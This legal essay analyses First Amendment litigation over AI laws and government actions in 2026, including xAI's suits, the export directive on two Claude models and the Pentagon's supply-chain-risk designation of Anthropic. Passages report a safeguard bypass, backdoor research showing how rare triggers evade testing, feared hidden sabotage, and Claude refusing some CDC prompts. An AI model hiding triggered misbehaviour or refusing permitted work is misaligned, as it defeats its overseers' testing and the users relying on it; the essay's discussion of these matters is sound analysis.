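| The model succeeded in 12 of 100 simulated attacks on a power grid. | A fact about a test | Scope 1 emissions |
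| Our framework requires extra safeguards only above 20 successes, so we added none. | A fact about the company's own policy | A social media company's existing terms of service |
| Nobody is likely to kill more than 50 people with this model. | A forecast | The climate-risk reports in SB 261 |
| The remaining risk is acceptable. | A value judgement | The climate-risk reports and the assessments of harm to children |

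A lawyer for the developer would say that the report's purpose is to forecast risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk by deaths and damage that haven't happened, so a company can't assess that risk just by counting successful attacks. It has to consider who might use the model, how well its safeguards will work and what else an attacker would need. Experts disagree about these questions at least as much as about glyphosate. Much of the risk also depends on what other people do with the model, so it resembles Scope 3 emissions more than Scope 1.

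California can reasonably reply that prediction alone doesn't make a disclosure ideological, since the same objection would then apply to a great deal of ordinary regulation. Federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks to their businesses, and those descriptions are predictions too. Drug labels warn of side effects that most patients will never have. SB 261 combined prediction with judgements about how companies should respond to a politically contested problem. SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer choose its own methods and thresholds, and doesn't require it to say that AI might cause human extinction. A developer that thinks that idea absurd can explain why, provided that it also describes the tests it ran.

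That reply is stronger for some parts of SB 53 than for others. In *X Corp.*, companies could also choose their own definitions of hate speech, and they still won, so a developer's freedom to choose its answer doesn't settle whether the state can demand one. But hate speech is a category of lawful opinion, and the judges suspected California of trying to influence which opinions companies allowed. A model's success rate in attacking power grids resembles a crash test result rather than an opinion, and I expect a court would treat it that way even if it rejected the forecast.

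The connection to commerce is another weakness. Someone who buys a chatbot to draft emails has little reason, as a customer, to care whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, because the danger falls mainly on people who aren't customers. Investors have a reason to care, since a disaster could bankrupt the company, and the majority in *Sanchez* counted their interest. The majority also rejected the argument that California should have limited emissions reporting to publicly traded companies. That helps the state because some leading AI developers have been privately owned.

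The level of scrutiny would change what California has to prove. Under *Zauderer*, it could rely on the public's interest in accurate information without having to show that a catastrophe is likely. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would need evidence that the reports do some good. That evidence could be modest, such as a study of whether developers fix more security flaws when outsiders can read about their tests. No study can measure a reduction in catastrophes, because there have been none.

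Under strict scrutiny, a court might fault a disclosure law because direct regulation would restrict less speech, even if the legislature chose disclosure as the milder option. In *Sanchez*, the judges faulted the climate-risk law partly because California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly. AI companies already publish some of their test results voluntarily, so a challenger would argue that a legal duty is unnecessary. The equivalent of regulating emissions directly would be regulating the development or release of dangerous models, as SB 1047 tried to do. If a legislature tried that instead, developers would argue that releasing a model is speech.

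Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring developers to disclose only facts where facts are enough. A duty to publish the number of attempts and successes in a test, and the safeguards in place during it, would be easier to defend than a duty to publish an overall judgement of risk. Raw results can mislead readers who don't know how hard the test was, but developers would presumably add their own interpretations without being required to.

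### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test of an AI disclosure law in an appeals court concerns California's AB 2013, which covers training data rather than catastrophic risks. The law was enacted in September 2024 and has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training data if the systems are available to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

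xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compelled it to speak and did so because of its views. It also claimed that disclosing its trade secrets would destroy its property, and that the law was too vague because it left words like "dataset" undefined. On the claim about viewpoint, xAI said that California wanted to expose data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so put pressure on what Grok says.

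Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the remark about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the text of the law. One customer might avoid a model because its data seemed politically slanted, but another might want to know whether it had been trained on medical research. Bernal concluded that the law probably regulated commercial speech because it helped people choose between products. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

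He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. Although he was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* except for misleading advertisements. His order describes xAI as asking for *Zauderer*, presumably as a fallback, even though that test favours the state. Applying *Central Hudson*'s intermediate scrutiny, Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought further evidence might show that they had little value or that the law demanded too much, and he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning. To get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

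Bernal's ruling was a fairly limited victory for California. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes the state's justice department celebrating a "key win", but Bernal had left xAI's main argument open for trial.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and its opening brief in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The company wants strict scrutiny. California answered in July that facts which help consumers compare AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

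Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief asking the court to apply *Zauderer*. They compared AB 2013 to a rule requiring an ingredient label. They argued that the usual definition of commercial speech, speech that proposes a transaction, fits compulsory reports badly because courts developed it for advertisements that companies choose to publish. They relied on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report pricing information. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported California on the free speech claim. It argued for a relaxed test where a law promotes accurate information about a commercial product (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

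The comparison with an ingredient label is convincing for most of the 12 topics, such as the list of data sources. But a developer must also describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why it cleaned or modified them. The court in *X Corp.* distinguished a company's policies from its reasons for them, and these two topics require reasons. It's harmless for a developer to explain that it removed duplicate web pages to save money, but explaining that it removed material it considered racist is more like the reports that X Corp. didn't have to file. xAI would have a better case against those two topics than against the whole law.

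Whether compliance is a burden may depend on how much detail the state requires. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), the coalition's supporters say xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. This weakens the claim about trade secrets. But a very general summary also tells consumers less, and Bernal had asked how useful the summaries would be.

The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026, nine days after *Sanchez*. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the recent rulings on drug prices and climate. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

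### What a broad ruling would do

If the court agreed with xAI that a compulsory report isn't commercial speech unless it proposes a sale, the frameworks and risk assessments under SB 53 would face strict scrutiny, and most would probably fail. The law's protection for employees who report dangers would be safer, because it doesn't make the company say anything. Incident reports might survive too, since the state obviously needs facts promptly after an accident.

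Transformer warns that such a ruling could endanger nearly any disclosure law, not just those about AI. It adds that even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a stronger basis for suing than the lenient test California wants. Benjamin Rashkovich, a lawyer on the coalition's brief, worries that repeated requests for injunctions could switch these laws on and off while models become more dangerous. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group in the coalition, compares the lawsuit to an existential risk, improbable but with enormous consequences.

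A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit seems unlikely to issue a broad ruling for xAI, because it normally has to follow the court's earlier published decisions, and both *Stolfi* and the first half of *Sanchez* count against xAI. Such a ruling would be more likely to come from a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges or from the Supreme Court, which might prefer Bennett's reasoning. Only the Supreme Court could bind the whole country. New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits, so judges there could disagree with a Ninth Circuit decision.

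The part of *Sanchez* that went against SB 261 is a greater threat to SB 53 than xAI's lawsuit is. xAI's case concerns facts about data that a company has already used. California could win it by arguing that the summaries resemble Scope 1 emissions disclosures, and still lose a later case about forecasts of catastrophe. A victory that depended on the difference between facts and predictions might even help the next challenger.

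The loss would also make limits on releasing models harder to defend, because developers hold much of the evidence a state would need to show that a model is dangerous. Opponents could then say, with some justification, that the state was relying only on conjecture.

### Colorado and the missing findings

xAI brought a second suit on 9 April 2026, against Colorado's SB 24-205. That law requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants. It covers important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. When xAI sued, the law was due to take effect on 30 June.

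*xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) reports xAI's claim that the law would make it change Grok's training and answers to fit Colorado's views, especially on race, and publish disclosures about how it reduces bias. xAI relied on *Moody*, the social media case, and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. It also objected that the law reached outside Colorado and used vague terms. The free speech claim seems strongest where the law affects what Grok says about a contested subject. It is weaker where an employer uses an AI system's score to reject someone, because the rejection is conduct even if the score consists of words.

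SB 24-205 exempts differences in treatment that are meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI argued in its equal protection claim that Colorado had drawn this distinction without any legislative findings. A legislature needs no findings under rational basis review, but if a court decided that the exemption classified people by race, it would apply strict scrutiny and look for solid evidence. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a city's rule reserving 30% of the value of its construction contracts for minority-owned subcontractors, largely because the city had not shown discrimination in its own construction industry.

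Missing findings would weaken Colorado's defense against the free speech claim but not necessarily defeat it. *Turner* requires substantial evidence, but a state can present evidence in court that legislators never wrote into the statute. The harm Colorado targeted, discrimination, was also easier to prove than a catastrophe. Amazon, for instance, had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after discovering that it marked down women's applications. Investigators can measure such bias by comparing how a hiring program treats thousands of similar applicants, but a legislature worried about a model escaping human control has much less to measure.

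## The US government's two actions against Anthropic in 2026

xAI sued over laws that legislators had debated in public. In 2026 the federal government acted against one of xAI's rivals, Anthropic, by letter and by social media post. In February and March it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a quarrel about military uses of its model Claude. In June it restricted access to two new Claude models because it feared that people could misuse them for hacking. The June order could raise the question of whether access to a model is speech. The lawsuits over the earlier actions don't raise it, because they concern what Anthropic said in public.

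### The export directive of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. It ordered the company to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a smaller group. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

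Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide that day. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Americans therefore lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, was also cut off. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

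BIS did not give details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. On this account, the risk was hypothetical and officials had inferred it from a test.

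If Anthropic is right, the directive removed very little danger, because a hacker could simply use another model. Ray Kidder made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb article by pointing out how much foreign scientists already knew. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government had not published its side. A demonstration on easy flaws also doesn't show what the method could do with difficult ones. An independent tester could have found out by giving harder tasks to Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, and to rival models.

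Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, arguing that if a single narrow method of bypassing safeguards were enough to withdraw a model, frontier developers could hardly release anything new. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal method, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company admitted that somebody probably would eventually, since no developer can yet make safeguards perfect. It aimed instead to make successful methods narrow or resource-intensive, and to catch misuse by monitoring.

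Anthropic's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Courts have demanded similar safeguards of licensing schemes since before *Bernstein*, though the statement contains no free speech argument. The directive gave Anthropic little chance to answer the charge or fix the fault, because the letter didn't specify either.

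Reports conflict on when and how the service returned. On 24 June, The Next Web reported that both models were still offline. TechSpot, covering the same customer's lawsuit, said Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks and extra compliance screening. If TechSpot is right, the restriction on foreign nationals was still in force, and Anthropic had found a way to apply it only to them.

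### Is using a model an export?

BIS used a rule that lets it notify a company, privately and in writing, that a particular export needs a licence. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, questions whether the rule fits. The regulation BIS cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the restriction covered foreign nationals of every country, including Canada and Britain, and BIS did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. BIS also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

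One issue in the essay is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Under export rules, someone in the United States who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer from Canada who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in this sense. A Canadian student in Boston who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

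The government could reply that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability through its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. In response, the essay draws a comparison to object code, which the rules exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

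That comparison is helpful but incomplete, since distillation may be a much more practical way to catch up with a rival. Still, the fear of distillation hardly justifies cutting off the student in Boston, because distillation takes a great many queries and a company could limit how many each customer sends.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who argues that weights are not speech, has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. Harvard Law Review notes that this would solve the problem of release, because the user receives the answer, but that BIS restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The theory would also weaken the government's position on free speech, because an order against answers on certain subjects depends on content, unlike an order against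 two named models.

The export rules exempt software already widely available, and the essay argues that Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. Sanctions law has a similar limit, the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials". The essay describes both as ways of writing First Amendment values into trade law.

However, the exemption for published software is in tension with the essay's main argument. If users never receive the model, Anthropic has hardly disseminated it, and if offering Fable 5 to the public does count as dissemination, foreign users have presumably received something. The developer of an open-weight model has a much better claim to the exemption, because anyone can download the software itself. That may be right as a matter of free speech, but it means the exemption best protects the models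 that are hardest to withdraw if the fear turns out to be justified.

### Legion's lawsuit and the idea of a test case

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada, and the directive shut them out. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic is not a party to the suit.

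Legion claims that the government exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argues that the models are informational materials, as Harvard Law Review reports. This argument comes close to a free speech claim, but it rests on a statute, so a judge could accept it without deciding whether the First Amendment covers what a model produces. Neither the Harvard Law Review essay nor The Next Web mentions a separate First Amendment claim. The case seems to have no public ruling.

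Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, has called for First Amendment test cases, lawsuits meant partly to establish a principle. Legion's suit is not a very good test case because Legion has strong statutory arguments, and courts usually avoid a constitutional question if a statute can settle the dispute. A better plaintiff might be an American who wants to read a model's answers, as Corliss Lamont wanted to read his Chinese magazine, and who is challenging an order that Congress clearly authorised.

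Such a plaintiff would still face difficulties. The government would say that it had restricted only foreigners, and that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for Americans. The plaintiff could answer that the shutoff was predictable, because BIS had demanded immediate compliance with a rule that Anthropic had no way to apply only to foreigners. A court would probably find the order content neutral and defer on national security, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. But in that case Congress had passed a law and the government had filed public evidence. If officials won't describe the harm they fear from Anthropic's models, a court can't tell whether that fear is more than conjecture.

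A test case can also set a precedent that weakens free speech claims. If the first appeals court ruling on access to a model came in a national security case with secret evidence, it might be much less favourable to speech than a ruling on, say, a state ban on political chatbots.

Ball also joined a brief supporting Anthropic in its other dispute with the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the brief among the filings. That dispute could not be his test case either, because neither side needs to show whether Claude is speech.

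### The quarrel over military uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not at first treat these terms as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

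That autumn the department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed the department to explain that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He made similar arguments publicly in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview in February.

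On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created mainly to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. On the 26th Amodei published a statement saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

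President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He told every federal agency to stop using its technology but gave some of them six months to change over. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Anthropic received two designations under two statutes, and on 9 March it challenged them in two courts.

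Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the first designation, the president's order and Hegseth's boycott. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction blocking all three. The department did not have to use Claude and could still choose another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including free speech, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge can grant summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, if the parties don't genuinely dispute any fact that matters.

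### The retaliation test

The government can violate the First Amendment without banning any speech, if it punishes someone for having spoken. To prove this kind of retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", meaning that it would deter an ordinary person from continuing.
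3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

If the plaintiff shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Proving that it could lawfully have done so is not enough.

The government argued that the dispute was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had taken part in a public debate about how governments should use AI. She relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court allowed the gun-rights group to sue a New York official who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. The government can therefore attack speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships.

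The government did not dispute the second element. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took effect, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers had contacted it. In a brief supporting the company, 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

For the third element, Lin relied on timing and on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, complained in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Few officials leave such direct evidence of motive, so the ruling is less useful to a company punished by more careful officials.

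The government's best argument was that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum gives this some support, since he threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected a contract term, and did so before Amodei's statement of 26 February. But Lin pointed out that the dispute was already in the news by then, and that no document mentioned a supply chain risk before the news coverage began. The department had also accepted the same restrictions for two years. Its lawyers now said they would fear sabotage even if Anthropic accepted the terms, so the refusal alone could not explain the punishment.

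Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. They balance its practical interests against the speaker's rights, using a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising it in a newspaper. Lin held that this test did not apply, because an ordinary customer can cancel a contract but can't forbid other companies to trade with the supplier. She added that the government would have lost under *Pickering* too.

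The retaliation test doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. Anthropic would have had the same claim if it made boots and Amodei had criticised the army's plans for them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. Congress might still be able to require every AI supplier to the military to allow all lawful uses, because such a general rule need not punish anyone for speaking.

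This helps explain why such varied groups supported Anthropic. The co-signatories of FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had fought SB 1047. Anthropic often calls for AI regulation, and groups that oppose much of it could still defend the company's right to do so.

The test would probably not help anyone challenge the June directive. BIS issued it while the government and Anthropic were in court, which might look suspicious. But nothing comparable to Hegseth's post or Michael's memo has emerged, and Anthropic itself called the directive a misunderstanding.

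### How Lin treated the feared sabotage

In most disputes over AI laws, the company calls the government's fear hypothetical, but here Lin did so herself. She described the "undisputedly hypothetical risk" that Anthropic might secretly poison its model by training Claude to misbehave in some hidden way. Officials had inferred this risk from their distrust of the company. They had no probability estimate, no test result and no incident in which Anthropic had tried to interfere with an operation.

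Michael's four-page memo was the government's whole justification. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives responded, in statements the government did not contradict, that once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, they said, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before using.

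Faced with this evidence, the government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael still warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he wrote only about updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that AI models are too opaque for the department to be sure of noticing if a hostile supplier put a weakness into a new version.

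This argument has more technical merit than the ruling suggests. In 2024 researchers, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Ordinary testing can easily miss a rare trigger of this kind. Suppose that a hidden instruction takes effect on 1 in 100,000 prompts. The chance that 10,000 randomly chosen test prompts will include at least one of them is

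1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or slightly less than 10%. A clever saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were even less likely to try.

But the government presented no such evidence. It did not show that the department's tests were inadequate or claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing software had found anything. If opacity alone justified a ban, the department would also have to stop using other companies' models, since every large language model is opaque and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

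Anthropic differed from those companies only in that the government distrusted it, largely because of what Anthropic had said. A supplier's statements can be good evidence of its intentions, for example if a contractor announces that he will sabotage a weapon. But Amodei had done nearly the opposite, by telling the department openly what Claude should not do and offering to help it move to another supplier. Lin observed that sabotage would be a surprising result of months of cordial negotiation.

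The officials' behaviour also cast doubt on their fear. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is weaker evidence than Lin suggested, because a customer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But it would still be strange to force a company to deliver software that you expected it to sabotage.

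Lin found that the measures went much too far even if the fear was genuine. A fear of secret changes to military software didn't explain why the State Department had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold trucks to the army could not use it for payroll. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. She thought ordinary procurement rules would have let the Pentagon remove Claude from its sensitive systems.

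She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. A chance to respond matters when a risk is hypothetical, because the party under suspicion often knows facts that would confirm the risk or rule it out. Anthropic could have told officials within a day that it had no remote access to Claude on their systems. Lin found no urgency that required officials to act first, as they may have to when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. The department decides when to install each new model, so it could have waited.

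The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Anthropic on a few points, including its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the outcome of the second case, in Washington.

### The appeals court that accepted the fear

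The second designation relied on a different and rarely used law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge it directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the department's AI purchases during a war. Judge Warren had weighed the harms of error in much the same way in 1979.

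On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He found "ample support" for this fear in Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

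Katsas and Lin were partly discussing different dangers. Lin considered secret sabotage, for which there was no evidence. Katsas considered the much more ordinary possibility that a model would refuse a soldier's request. There was a small precedent in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Nobody suggested malice, but a refusal in battle could be dangerous even without it.

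The statutes also differ: the law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. Katsas could therefore say he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

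That reading is so broad that almost any AI developer could be a supply chain risk, since every developer arranges how its model behaves and every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her view seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the words better. A buyer can find an open restriction in the contract and buy something else, but cannot protect itself in that way against a hidden one.

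The two rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because the same officials imposed both designations in the same week after the same quarrel. The second designation's narrower scope may explain part of the difference. It concerned the department's own work and did not ban Claude across the government or forbid contractors to use it for other customers. A government can more easily show that it would have taken a limited step anyway. But the department still had to explain why it had tolerated the restrictions for so long and objected only after the dispute became public.

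As a result, the department could keep removing Claude from its systems and from its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling still blocked the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing partly that the panel had ignored plain evidence of retaliation for the company's speech about AI safety. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If a court accepted such warnings as a reason to exclude the company that gave them, other developers would say less about the dangers they find, and governments would lose some of the evidence they need to regulate.

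The administration told the court on 18 November that the case raised no question important enough for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three other major cases (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

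## The 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge to treat Anthropic and four of its rivals as dangerous and stop them from developing more capable models. Anthropic itself went to court that year because officials had called it dangerous. No statute forbids such models, so the judge would have to rely on California's general law on business practices. The order would go much further than SB 1047 because it would stop a developer regardless of its own safety test results.

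### The claim and the order

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in the Superior Court in San Francisco, a state trial court. The lawyers listed in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, the nonprofit that backed California's training-data law against xAI.

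The suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). That law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, and a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another law. The nonprofits rely mainly on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community, such as a factory fouling a town's air. They also invoke state policies that promote safe frontier AI and protect computers from unauthorised access (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Finally, they cite a California law that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused a harm autonomously, but that law doesn't make anybody liable for a harm that hasn't happened.

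The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction against building or deploying any system more capable than a company's best current model. Nagle reports that they also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research autonomously, because they fear the technology could improve itself until nobody can control it.

No company had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and there seems to have been no hearing or ruling since. Any account of a free speech defence is therefore a prediction about what the companies could argue.

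Other plaintiffs have made similar requests. In 2023, a group of anonymous internet users asked a federal court to temporarily freeze OpenAI's products, partly because of the risk to humanity, Courthouse News reported. A Hawaii resident later asked another federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI demonstrated its safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in todayheadline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

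State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and its Department of Legal Affairs also alleged a public nuisance. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

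### Is training a model expression?

The nonprofits are private, but a judge's order is government action, so the First Amendment limits what the judge can do for them. The nonprofits want to stop training as well as release, so the companies would have to show that the First Amendment covers training.

The best authority for the free speech objection is *Brown*, the video game case, in which the Supreme Court wrote, "Whether government regulation applies to creating, distributing, or consuming speech makes no difference." A state can't avoid the rule against censoring novels by forbidding people to type them. If a finished language model is a compilation of speech, as Paradis argues, then its makers compile that speech by training the model.

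The plaintiffs could answer that a training run is arithmetic repeated on thousands of chips for weeks, during which nobody reads or says anything. They could add that if the finished model is a tool, training it is a form of manufacturing. Much the same procedure produces models that predict the shapes of proteins, and few people would call training those models authorship.

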